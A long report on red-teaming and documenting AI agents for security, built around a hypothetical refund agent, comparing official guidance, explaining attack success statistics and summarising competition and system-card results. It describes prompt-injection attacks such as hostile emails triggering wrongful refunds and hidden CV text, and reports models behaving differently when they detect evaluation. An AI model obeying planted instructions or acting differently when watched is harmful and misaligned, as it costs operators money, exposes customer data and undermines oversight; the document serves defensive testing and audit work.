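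### Who tests, and when to test again

ETSI gives little guidance on which attacks to try but has firmer rules on who must test. It requires developers to test everything they release as part of a security assessment. It also requires the organisation that puts the system to use to test it again before deployment, with the developer's support. Both the software firm and the retailer would therefore have to test the refund agent. ETSI recommends that they use independent testers with relevant skills and that the software firm share its findings with the retailer.

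In the earlier example, the software firm switched the refund agent to a newer model in June without repeating its March tests. ETSI recommends new security testing after any major update and requires companies to re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use. The firm could not claim to follow the standard if it skipped the June test and relied on the scores its model supplier had published.

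The standard also requires developers who find a security threat they can't resolve to tell the organisation running the system, which must in turn tell its users. This requirement suits prompt injection particularly well because no developer can yet guarantee that a model will ignore hidden instructions. The software firm should therefore warn the retailer about them, preferably in writing. The warning protects the firm, and the retailer then has little excuse for allowing refunds of any amount to any card.

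Both government documents recommend releasing agents gradually. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise using continuing evaluations to decide when to expand or reduce an agent's freedom. The retailer might let the agent only propose refunds for the first month, then let it pay refunds of up to €20 without approval, and raise that limit if nothing goes wrong. IMDA also advises starting with trained users and lower-risk internal systems.

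### Limits on what the agent can do

All three official documents support least privilege, which means giving a system only the access its task requires. ETSI requires it, along with a risk assessment of each permission. A developer can use ordinary software tests to verify limits on the refund tool, such as paying only the original card, and these tests give far more certainty than any measurement of the model.

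The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners go further on identity. Each agent should have its own cryptographic keys and be listed in a register, and other systems should refuse any unlisted agent or key. Agents should receive temporary credentials for sensitive actions and authenticate before each one. Without these controls, several agents might share one account, and the log would show that the account paid a refund but not which agent did it.

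IMDA also wants each agent to have its own identity, and suggests linking it to a responsible person, department or supervising agent. People should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves, and the company should record each delegation. IMDA acknowledges that this is difficult with current identity systems, which are generally designed for one person with fixed permissions. An agent may act for several employees with different rights and create temporary helper agents. ETSI's standard requires general access controls but does not address agent identity.

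Human approval is harder to get right. IMDA recommends it for irreversible actions, such as making payments and sending communications. If the retailer followed this literally, an employee would have to approve every €40 refund and every routine reply, which would leave little reason to use an agent. But IMDA also accepts that people can't supervise everything at scale. It describes an arrangement in which a person approves only payments above a set amount, though the retailer has to choose that amount itself.

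The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when an action needs approval, because a hijacked agent could otherwise classify its own fraudulent refund as routine. Under ETSI's standard, a company that relies on human oversight to control a risk must design and verify technical measures that make the oversight work.

A person who sees 200 valid requests a day may approve the next one without reading it. IMDA therefore recommends short, clear requests, training for the people who approve them, and regular audits of whether the approvals are still effective. A tester could do such an audit by adding fake requests for fraudulent refunds to the queue and counting how many the staff approve.

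The clearest disagreement is about which tasks agents should do at all. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise limiting them to low-risk, non-sensitive work. Singapore's IMDA sets no such limit. It asks companies to weigh how much harm an agent could do and how likely that is, and it mentions financial transactions as a use that needs high accuracy. The refund agent reads customer records and moves money, so it arguably goes beyond the agencies' advice, but it could be acceptable under IMDA's framework with tight limits. The agencies' position looks too cautious for €40 refunds to the original card, but about right for an agent that can change bank details.

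### What to record

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners ask for human-readable logs of an agent's tool calls, its exchanges with other agents and any change in its privileges. They would also deny agents write access to logs and hold any request to delete logs until a person approved it. In one of their scenarios, a malicious insider asks an agent that installs updates to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because it has broad write access.

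Logging everything is a problem because agents produce huge amounts of repetitive text. IMDA suggests that companies first decide what the logs are for, and give priority to risky actions such as payments and database changes. Companies should also decide in advance how to respond to each type of alert. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, but a serious one might stop the agent until someone has looked at it.

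ETSI requires developers to keep an audit trail covering the system's models, datasets and prompts, and recommends a log of changes to the standing instructions. The organisation running the system must log what the system and its users do. After the August fraud, these records would show which model was running and whether anyone had edited the refund policy in July.

The standard doesn't specify how long to keep the records, but it requires a company retiring a system to securely delete the "applicable data and configuration details". This could destroy evidence the company needs later, because people can generally bring product liability claims in Europe for ten years. The word "applicable" can be read to allow an archive of test results and old configurations, and a careful company would keep one.

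All three documents also give much more guidance on logging the agent's work than on what a test report should contain. A company could follow the logging advice closely and still document its red-teaming only in a one-page summary.

### The documents compared

| Document | Tests named | Controls named | Records asked for | Pass mark | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Red-teaming, adversarial and penetration tests, attempts to evade safeguards, tests of groups of agents | Least privilege, an identity for each agent, isolation, human approval of high-impact actions | Tool calls, exchanges between agents, privilege changes, decisions | None | Advice |
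| IMDA, January version | Task execution, policy compliance, tool calling, robustness, red-teaming | Least privilege, agent identity, human approval of high-stakes or irreversible actions, gradual release | Agent actions, with priority for risky ones; delegations of authority | None | Voluntary |
| ETSI | Security testing before release and again before deployment; no specific attacks | Least privilege, access control, human oversight, incident and recovery plans | Audit trail for models, data and prompts; system and user actions | None | Voluntary standard, with no link to an EU law |
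| OWASP's two lists | No test procedure; 20 entries that testers can turn into attacks | Suggested measures for each risk | No separate list | None | Voluntary |

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners come close to explaining why the pass-mark column is empty. They write that results from current evaluation methods can change with small differences in wording, vary between scenarios and only partly reflect real use. They say these gaps make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible", so they advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritise containment and reversibility over efficiency. This advice is sensible when measurements are so unreliable. For example, if nobody can tell whether one in a hundred or one in a thousand hostile emails succeeds against the refund agent, a €40 limit on each refund is more useful than a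 better estimate.

The other two leave the decision to the company. IMDA tells organisations to judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable, and ETSI lets the organisation running a system consider cost and its own "corporate risk tolerance" when it chooses controls. This works well enough for the retailer's refund budget, since the retailer bears the loss, but less well for customers' addresses and order histories, because customers would suffer from a leak and had no say in how much risk to accept.

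### NIST's work on agents

NIST has several projects on agents besides its request for information. On 17 February 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry-led standards, open protocols for agents, and research on agent security and identity. The initiative doesn't require developers to run any tests.

A paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre, also from February, proposes a project to show how companies could apply existing identity standards to agents. This includes how an agent proves its identity, who authorises its actions, and how a log links those actions to a person. These are largely the problems that IMDA describes as unsolved. As a proposal, the paper sets no requirements either.

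The control overlays are likely to matter more for testing. NIST's SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security controls, and an overlay selects and adapts the controls that suit one kind of system. In August 2025, NIST proposed overlays for AI, with separate ones for single agents and for groups of agents. A companion volume to the catalogue describes how to check each control by examining documents, interviewing staff or testing the system. An overlay could therefore turn "give the agent least privilege" into something that two assessors would check in roughly the same way.

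### How voluntary guidance gains force

Customers can make guidance binding through their contracts. Federal agencies generally have to choose their security controls from NIST's catalogue, so a firm that wants to sell them an agent may have to meet a NIST overlay that no law imposes on the firm directly. ETSI's standard has a similar effect, because a company that follows it must carry out due diligence on outside providers and should make sure that they follow the standard too. A retailer that adopts the standard has to examine the software firm that supplies its agent, and the software firm has to examine the company that supplies its model.

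Security information is hardest to get from the model company, which has little reason to answer a questionnaire from a small customer. ETSI partly addresses this by requiring an organisation that uses a poorly documented model to assess the risk, add its own safeguards and justify the choice in writing, for example because no other supplier exists. If a supplier can't offer features such as separate identity tokens and logs of tool calls, IMDA advises the customer to look for an alternative, build its own or give the agent less to do.

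Insurers can enforce guidance through their application forms. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers said the company had wrongly stated on its application that it used multi-factor authentication, a login check that needs more than a password. The company soon agreed to give up the policy. An insurer that asks whether a person approves an agent's large payments could likewise seek to cancel the policy of a retailer that answers "yes" and later switches the approval step off. The retailer could then lose its cover when it needed to make a claim, even though no regulator had required the approval step.

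Auditors prefer yes-or-no requirements, so ETSI's standard suits them better than general advice. They can check whether a firm tested the system before release, has an audit trail and has published a way to report vulnerabilities. ETSI has a companion document on assessing conformance, and certification schemes can build on the same kind of checklist. But without a pass mark, an auditor who confirms that a test took place may have no basis for saying that the result was good enough.

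Singapore's framework is voluntary but can still matter in court. Conventus Law notes that it applies whether a company builds its own agents or uses someone else's. The company is accountable for the agents in either case, so if it ignored the framework, it would have to defend its precautions without being able to cite compliance with it.

Either side could quote the agencies' statement that reliable validation is nearly impossible. The developer of the refund agent could argue that no test was certain to find the attack, so missing it was not careless. The claimant could answer that a developer who knew its tests were unreliable should have limited what the agent could do. The claimant probably has the better argument, because the same document recommends those limits and most of them are inexpensive.

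## How an agent is tested and what a result shows

In March, before the retailer switches on the refund agent, the software firm behind it needs to know how easily a stranger could take control of the agent. No law or standard gives the firm a complete testing procedure, but it can put one together from official guidance, published research and the practice of the large AI developers. Much of the work comes before the first test attack.

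### Listing what the agent can do

The firm starts with an inventory. Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider's basic task under European law is to list all of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. The list also serves as a plan for the attacks, since testers are unlikely to attack a tool that nobody wrote down. For the refund agent it might look like this:

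| Action | What it touches | What an attacker could want |
|---|---|---|
| Read support emails | Text from anyone | A way to get instructions to the model |
| Look up orders | Names, addresses, purchase histories | Another customer's data |
| Issue refunds | The retailer's money | A payment to the wrong card, or for a purchase nobody made |
| Send replies | Anyone's inbox | A way to get stolen data out |
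| Write order notes | Text that another agent reads overnight | A way to get instructions to that agent |

The firm should build this list from the software as it will run, because design documents can leave out a tool that a programmer added for a demonstration and forgot to remove.

### Deciding what counts as a successful attack

A test needs a more specific goal than "make the agent misbehave". Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, built each test case from an ordinary task, a place where an attacker could plant text, a harmful action and detailed criteria for success. A case for the refund agent could use an email about a late parcel. The attacker controls the body of the email and wants a refund on an order that arrived safely. The attack succeeds if the payment company's test server receives the refund command, so two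 testers would score the result the same way.

The harmful action in a test should resemble the agent's normal work, because that makes it much harder to notice than something like suddenly deleting files. In one of the researchers' cases, an agent sorting a user's emails receives a hidden instruction to mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so that the user misses the deadline. Paying one refund too many is similarly hard to notice.

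The firm then sets its pass mark before anyone runs an attack, as the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. It needs a separate figure for each goal. It might accept a success rate below 1% for wrongful refunds within the €40 limit, but only 0.1% for leaks of another customer's address. Refunds to a card that didn't pay for the order need no percentage, because ordinary code can block them every time.

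### Attacking through every input

The main measurement is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Testers measure it on a copy of the agent that is isolated from live systems and uses invented customers and a fake payment server. They try the main categories of attack, such as hidden instructions, text that imitates the retailer's rules, false claims of authority, and requests spread over several messages.

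Firms need to test each route into the model separately, including emails, attachments, order notes and text returned by a payment server. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rarely failed when hostile text arrived directly in a chat but failed more often when the text came through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). A firm that tested only the chat window would overestimate its agent's safety.

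The official advice to repeat each test applies even to attacks that are known to work. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same model, many failed.

### Checking the limits outside the model

The next tests leave out the model. The tester sends commands straight to the refund tool to pay a different card, pay €41, or refund the same order twice, and the tool should reject each one. The tester should also try 200 separate refunds of €40, because a limit on each payment doesn't limit the total.

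Permission checks that look at one action at a time can miss harm that comes from a sequence of actions. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) illustrates this with a customer-service agent much like this one. The agent opens a support ticket that contains hidden instructions and then discloses account data. Each action passes the check because the agent is allowed to read tickets and to answer customers.

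For the refund agent, the tester would check whether the agent can open one customer's record and then email a different person. Blocking this sequence requires a program outside the model that tracks the agent's earlier steps. Kaptein and colleagues propose such a program, but their paper has no experimental results, so a firm that builds one has to test the program as well as the agent.

### Fixing and testing again

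Suppose 4 of 300 hostile emails produce a wrongful refund. The firm adds a filter, sends the same 300 emails again and gets no wrongful refunds. This is weak evidence that the filter works, because the firm had seen those emails when it designed the filter. The firm needs to test it with new attacks from someone who hasn't seen the filter.

OpenAI follows this principle in one of its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. Half the prompts came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests.

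The firm should also rerun its ordinary cases, because a filter that stops every hostile email but also blocks half the honest complaints leaves the agent unable to do its job properly. The old attacks are worth keeping because a later update can bring back a weakness the firm has fixed.

### What a clean result proves

Say the retest goes perfectly, with 300 new attacks and no successes. The true success rate could still be about 1%. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask which values of p would make such a clean run very unlikely, meaning a chance below 5%. The boundary is where

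(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

This shortcut is called the rule of three, and it uses 3 because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 attempts, it gives an upper limit of 1%.

The firm can also use the rule to plan the test. To support a pass mark of 1%, it needs about 300 attempts with no successes, and for 0.1% it needs about 3,000. If one attempt in 300 succeeds, the measured rate is 0.33%, but the upper limit rises to about 1.6%, so the firm can no longer claim with the same confidence that the true rate is below 1%.

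A low rate can still be enough for an attacker. At 0.5% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

Another 100 attempts raise it to 63%, and emails cost almost nothing to send. If the firm sells the same agent to many retailers, the attacker can send one email to each, and no retailer will see a suspicious pattern.

The fraudster's expected gain depends heavily on the refund limit. At a rate of 0.5%, 100 hostile emails produce half a wrongful refund on average, so the fraudster can expect €20 with a €40 limit and €1,000 with a €2,000 limit.

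### Why attackers who adapt break the arithmetic

Both calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier attempts. But a fraudster can reword an email after a refusal, so the fiftieth attempt may have a much better chance than the first. The 39% figure can therefore be far too low for a skilled attacker. It also excludes repeat frauds, although a fraudster will send an email again once it works.

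The rule of three covers only attacks of the kind the testers tried, in the proportions they tried them. A new kind of attack may have a completely different success rate. The rule also assumes that the attempts are independent, and they may not be. If the testers' 300 emails are small variations on ten ideas, the firm arguably has closer to ten independent attempts. Ten attempts with no successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 26%.

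*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) documents the same problem in published defences, several of which looked strong against fixed attacks but failed once attackers adapted to them. A firm can reduce the problem by letting its testers see each response and try again, and by paying them for successful attacks. The result still can't guarantee security, because a later attacker may be more skilled than the testers.

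### The Gray Swan competition

The best public data on skilled people attacking agents comes from a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran in late 2025. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers helped design it, and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) contributed to the analysis.

Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. The scenarios covered agents that use tools, write code, or operate a computer through its screen. The organisers hid the models' names so that participants couldn't target a particular company.

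In each scenario the participant wrote the hostile part of an email, file or web page, and the agent then carried on with its task. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. In most scenarios, a model also scored the agent's final answer, and the attack counted only if the answer gave the user no sign of what had happened.

After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attack attempts, of which 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in all 37.

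Tool-using agents, which include the refund agent, had the highest average rate at 4.8%, compared with 3.1% for agents operating a screen and 2.5% for coding agents. More capable models weren't reliably safer. The correlation between a model's score on a hard science exam and its resistance to attack was weak and not statistically significant.

These rates understate the retailer's risk because they count an attack as successful only if the agent's reply hides it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, whether or not the reply hid the attack, which is roughly twice its official rate. The more robust models did so in 1% to 3%. The refund agent's reply goes to the fraudster, who won't complain if it mentions the refund, so the retailer should count every wrongful payment, whatever the reply contains.

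The competition also made attacks easier than they would be in real life, because participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A real fraudster has to guess what tools the agent has. But participants had only one message per attempt, so they couldn't build up an attack over several exchanges. The researchers call their figures an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, and warn against treating them as a measure of how secure a product is in use. Most of the models also ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, which may have affected the results.

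The attempts were not independent. Several models' failures rose more steeply after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found a method that worked and kept using it. One template, with only small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models, and a single participant contributed all of those attacks. A firm that hires five average testers could easily miss attacks that one exceptional tester would find.

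The researchers also reran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked against the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked against Opus 4.5. If the software firm collected its attacks in March by beating a weak model, the model that replaces it in the refund agent in June may resist them all and still fail against attacks developed for the new model.

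CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that such comparisons can help customers choose a model, and that security tests must keep changing because attackers do. Gray Swan has since repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report also describes a three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on agent products as customers use them, which should come closer to the retailer's situation than a test of models in prepared scenarios.

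A published rate also depends on which attacks the testers count. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes an earlier and larger contest in which participants made 1.8 million attacks on 22 models and succeeded more than 60,000 times, again about 3%. When the organisers built a benchmark from that data, the success rate was close to 100% for every agent they tested. The figures differ because the first includes all the failed attempts, while the second measures attacks that the organisers selected for being hard to resist.

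### Results in developers' system cards

Developers publish newer figures when they release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, is unusually useful because it reports results for the same model under several kinds of attack. The comparison is still useful even though Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2. The safeguards in the last column are programs that inspect incoming text for hidden instructions and, in the browser test, also block dangerous actions.

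| Test | Attacker | Success rate without those safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 37 scenarios | Fixed set of 1,804 attacks | 0.1% after one attempt, 1.0% after 15 | Not reported |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Automated, 200 attempts per scenario | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, the same 40 scenarios | Stronger automated attacker, 200 attempts per scenario | 56.87% | 12.80% |
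| Operating a screen, 14 scenarios | Automated, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Browsing, 110 scenarios | Attacks prepared against an older model, 10 attempts per scenario | 2.64% | 0% |

The two coding tests used the same model and scenarios, but for the second, Gray Swan trained its automated attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. The attacker's success rate rose from 9% to 57%. The ranking of the models also changed. Claude Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the first attacker, failing in 2.68% of attempts, but it failed in 90.93% against the second and ranked below Fable 5.1. A customer could have chosen a different model depending on which test they read.

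Anthropic calls the stronger attacker a stress test and doesn't expect real attackers to do as well. Gray Swan had trained it on the scenarios used in the test, and a real attacker who made 200 attempts would risk detection. These are fair reasons not to read 57% as a forecast, but they don't justify relying on the 9% figure instead, since the first attacker had the same advantages.

In the first coding test, the 9% average success rate did not apply evenly across scenarios. Nine of the 40 scenarios withstood all 200 attempts, whereas if every attempt had the same 9% chance, at least one would almost certainly have succeeded in each scenario. For the refund agent, a list of the tasks that failed would be more useful than the overall rate, because the firm could restrict those tasks first.

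Fable 5.1 didn't answer most of the coding requests, because a filter for cybersecurity topics passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack in the second coding test was against Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests with no failures. Using the rule of three to put its true failure rate below about 0.1% would be misleading, because the filter had already removed many of the requests and the rest weren't a random sample. A firm that rents a model with this kind of fallback should record which model answered each attempt.

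The browser result of 0% needs similar care. None of the 1,100 attempts succeeded, so the upper limit on the success rate is about 0.3% by the rule of three. But the attackers made ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios. If attempts in the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, it is fairer to use 110 in the calculation, which raises the limit to 2.7%. The attackers had also prepared their attacks against an older model and didn't adapt them to the new safeguards.

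For a tool-using agent like the refund agent, the relevant figure in Anthropic's card is a 0.0% attack success rate after 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark. That is an excellent result, but it comes from a fixed set of attacks, which Anthropic warns can give a false sense of security. The card has no adaptive test for this kind of agent, so the software firm would have to run one itself or pay someone to do it.

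OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra reports the share of attacks the model resisted rather than the share that succeeded. Resistance to instructions hidden in outside content rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the attack success rate fell to 0.21%. At that rate, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would still have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI used its automated attacker, GPT-Red, both to train the model and to test it, so the figure probably overstates the model's resistance to attackers who work differently. The company also dropped two older tests because recent models' scores were too high to tell one model from another.

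Anthropic's 0.1% and OpenAI's 0.21% are not comparable, because the attacks, tasks and safeguards all differ. Even one company's figures can mix different test conditions. Gray Swan found that some runs it had labelled "without thinking" for earlier cards had let the model reason before acting, because a default setting had changed.

### What a low rate leaves open

A test result applies only to the tools the agent had when it was tested. If the retailer lets the refund agent change delivery addresses in July, the March result doesn't cover attempts to redirect someone's parcel. A failure rate for one kind of task doesn't apply to another either. In the competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 8.9% of attempts when it used tools and 16.2% when it operated a screen.

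Raising the refund limit from €40 to €500 doesn't change the measured rate, but each success costs over twelve times as much. The higher limit also gives better attackers a reason to try, and they may be more skilled than the March testers were.

Models can also behave differently when they detect a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs that this awareness shaped a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2.

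Long tasks are harder to test than short ones. An agent that works for hours reads more material from strangers, and something it read early can affect a payment it makes much later. Kaptein and colleagues report that agents may take from a handful of steps to thousands, and that the same agent can take different steps each time it does the same task. A tester can therefore sample only a small part of what a long-running agent might do. Anthropic acknowledges that its automated audit of model behaviour covers very long tasks and several agents working together relatively thinly.

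A group of agents can also fail even when each agent has passed its own test. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a bank that must keep confidential information about pending deals away from its traders. One agent advises clients and another trades, and each stays within its permissions. The advisory agent reads about a deal and then asks the trading agent for help with a task, and the exchange combines information the bank has to keep apart. To find this problem, a tester has to run the agents together and track what information passes between them.

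## The file that records the testing

A regulator or judge who wants to know how the software firm tested the refund agent did not watch the tests in March and has to work from documents. Some kinds of document prove far more than others:

| Document | Who writes it | Who reads it | What it can prove | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act technical documentation | Provider of a high-risk system | Authorities and outside assessors | What the provider built and tested, and who signed the results | That the tests were hard enough |
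| Model Report | Signatory of the European code | AI Office | Why the company judged the model's risks acceptable | That a customer's agent is secure |
| System card | Developer of a model or agent | Anyone | What the company told the public | What it left out |
| Safety case | Developer | Managers, regulators, large customers | How the evidence supports a claim of safety | That the argument covers every danger |
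| Action log | The agent's software, automatically | Investigators | What the agent did | Why the model produced that action |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Outside certification body | Customers, insurers | That the company has procedures for managing AI | That any particular agent resists attack |
| AIUC-1 certificate | Outside auditor | Customers, insurers | That an agent met the scheme's requirements when assessed | That it still would after a change |

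### Technical documentation under the AI Act

The CV agent needs technical documentation before it goes on sale. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, the documentation must cover the system's version and purpose, any outside models or tools the provider built on, the trade-offs the provider made, and why the metrics suit the system. It must also include "test logs and all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons".

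The date shows whether the test came before the release and before the latest model change, and the signature identifies someone an investigator can question. The investigator can use the logs to recount the results. If the report gives 4 successes in 300 doctored CVs, the logs should contain 300 entries, and the investigator can read the 296 scored as failures to check whether the firm scored them fairly.

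Annex IV's separate entry on security reads, in full, "cybersecurity measures put in place". A provider could answer it with a list of filters. The results of attacks on those filters belong under the testing entry, but the annex doesn't mention adversarial testing by name.

Article 17 of the AI Act, marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also requires the provider to write down which tests it runs before, during and after development, and how often. An authority can compare those procedures with the test reports. If the procedures call for a test after every change of model, and the model changed in June but the file has no report of a test, the provider has broken its own rule.

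Under Article 11, smaller firms may present the documentation on a simplified form that the Commission must draw up. Many companies that build agents will qualify, so how useful their files are will depend on how much test detail the form requires.

An authority can obtain all this with a reasoned request. An employer that buys the CV agent normally sees only the instructions for use, unless its contract gives it more.

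### Model Reports and system cards

Besides the justification and random samples described earlier, a Model Report must include other information that could later serve as evidence. The code, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires the company to describe how it decided to proceed, whether outsiders informed that decision, and its assumptions about how customers will build the model into their systems. Every update needs a date, a version number and an account of what changed and why, which makes it harder for the company to rewrite its reasoning after an incident.

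If the model company assumed that its customers would cap payments, its conclusions don't cover a refund agent without a cap. The software firm may never learn of this assumption, because the full report goes to the AI Office. The code requires a public summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the model company can remove sensitive commercial details from it.

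The software firm can read the model's system card, but the developer largely chooses what goes into it. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 included both the 9% and the 57% attack success rates for the same coding scenarios. If Anthropic had published only the lower figure, readers would not have known about the higher one.

A system card is still good evidence of what a developer told its customers, and a false figure in one could support a claim of deception. The software firm should save a copy of the card on the day it chooses a model, since developers sometimes revise their cards. The card can't replace the firm's own tests, because the developer has never seen the refund tool.

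### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and oil platforms. The author starts with one broad claim and divides it into smaller ones until each rests on a test or a fact that somebody can check.

For the refund agent, the broad claim might be that wrongful refunds can't cost the retailer more than €12,000 in a 30-day month. This is true if the refund tool stops at €400 a day and the agent has no other way to pay anyone. An ordinary software test can settle whether the daily limit works. Ruling out other payment routes depends on whether the firm's inventory of tools is complete. Neither condition depends on how often the model follows a hostile email, which testers find hardest to measure.

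A critic can dispute one step of such an argument without disputing the whole. This safety case covers only money, so an agent that leaked every customer's address could still satisfy it. A Model Report has some of the same structure, because the company must justify its decision and list the conditions under which the justification would fail.

### Action logs

High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetimes. The European Commission's *Article 12* page defines these events by their purpose, which is to help people spot risks and substantial modifications and to support monitoring after release. For remote biometric identification, the page lists specific information to record, including the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result.

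The CV agent has no such list. Its provider might log that the agent ranked an applicant first, but not the white text in the CV that caused the ranking. The decision would then look normal in the log, much as in the stolen-privileges scenario in the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance.

To be useful after an attack, the refund agent's log should contain the email exactly as the model received it, including any invisible text. It should also identify the model and the version of its standing instructions, and include the full refund command, the payment company's response and the name of anyone who approved the payment. An investigator can then see what the agent read and what it did, but can only infer how the two are connected. Many models write out their reasoning, but that text doesn't always accurately describe what produced the action.

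### Certificates

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. A certification body examines the company's policies, risk assessments and division of responsibilities, and usually issues a three-year certificate with annual checks. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) calls the standard the strongest available signal of due diligence, but says it covers organisational governance and not the technical evidence that the AI Act requires. The paper was written before the Official Journal cited EN 18286, the European standard on quality management, which may now be worth more to European providers than ISO/IEC 42001.

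A certified firm could have an excellent procedure for approving changes and still approve an agent that pays refunds to any card. Customers should also read the scope printed on the certificate, because the certificate may cover only one office or product line.

AIUC-1 is closer to what the retailer needs because it applies to agents. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also works on insurance for agents. The scheme combines an audit of the applicant's controls with repeated outside tests, including attempts to manipulate the agent and misuse its tools. Its insurance work gives the start-up a reason to care about real losses, but it also has a commercial interest in issuing certificates. The certificate has no special status under the AI Act. If the refund agent was certified in March, the retailer would need to ask in June whether the certificate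 covered the new model.

### How long the records must last

The retention rules vary widely:

| Record | Minimum period | Counted from |
|---|---|---|
| Technical and quality-management documentation for a high-risk system | 10 years | The system's release |
| Automatic logs of a high-risk system that the provider controls | 6 months | Not stated, but presumably each entry |
| Model documentation under the European code | 10 years | The model's release |
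| Incident records under the code | 5 years | The incident or the document, whichever is later |
| Key decisions under the code | None stated | Not applicable |

The ten-year rule starts to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as the CV agent, on 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 18* page. Suppose the agent wrongly rejects an applicant in January 2028. The provider might delete the log in July, and the applicant might sue in September. The provider would still have its test reports, which it would have to keep until at least December 2037, but they would not show what happened to this applicant.

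According to Osborne Clarke's text, six months is only a minimum, because the period must also suit the system's purpose. A provider would struggle to argue that six months suits a recruitment tool if rejected applicants have longer than that to sue. But CVs are full of personal information, which data protection law forbids a company to keep longer than it needs. A sensible compromise is to delete routine entries on schedule but keep everything connected with a complaint. In the United States, a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit generally has to preserve the relevant records, even if it would normally delete them.

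The code's ten-year rule covers descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safety measures, as well as what the company knows about how others build the model into their systems. The company must also keep track of the key decisions in its risk assessment, so it can show the AI Office that it followed the code. It may keep these records in different places and compile them when the AI Office asks.

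Writing the record afterwards is convenient for the company but weakens the evidence, because someone who describes a March decision in October already knows what went wrong in August. American courts make a similar distinction. They generally admit routine business records made at or near the time of an event, but in *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943) the Supreme Court rejected a railway's record of its driver's account of a crash because the statement's main use was in litigation, not in running a railway. A company can avoid the problem by keeping the original emails and meeting notes and compiling only an index to them.

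### What the refund agent's file would contain

The AI Act probably doesn't require technical documentation for the refund agent. A firm that expects to defend itself one day could still borrow the structure of Annex IV and keep:

- the exact version of the agent for each period, including the model, standing instructions, tools and refund limits;
- the inventory of actions and possible attacks, and the pass marks, with the date the firm set them and its reasons;
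- the full record of all 300 attacks from March, including who wrote them, what the attackers knew and how many tries they had;
- the four wrongful refunds, the filter the firm added, and the results of the new attacks on it;
- the decision to release, signed by the person who made it, with the risks that person knew about;
- every later change, with either a new test report or a written reason for not testing;
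- the model company's system card and the contract terms on testing;
- the warnings and recommended limits that the firm sent to the retailer;
- complaints, incidents and what the firm did about them.

The retailer would keep the live logs, the limits it chose and the names of the employees who could stop the agent. The contract should give each company access to the other's records after an incident.

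After the August fraud, an investigator could take the model version from the log of the wrongful refund and look for a matching test report. The March report describes a different model, so the investigator would look next for the June entry. If the firm wrote in June that it had run 50 of the old attacks and postponed the rest because of a staff shortage, a court may think that careless. If there is no June entry, the court may conclude that nobody considered whether to retest.

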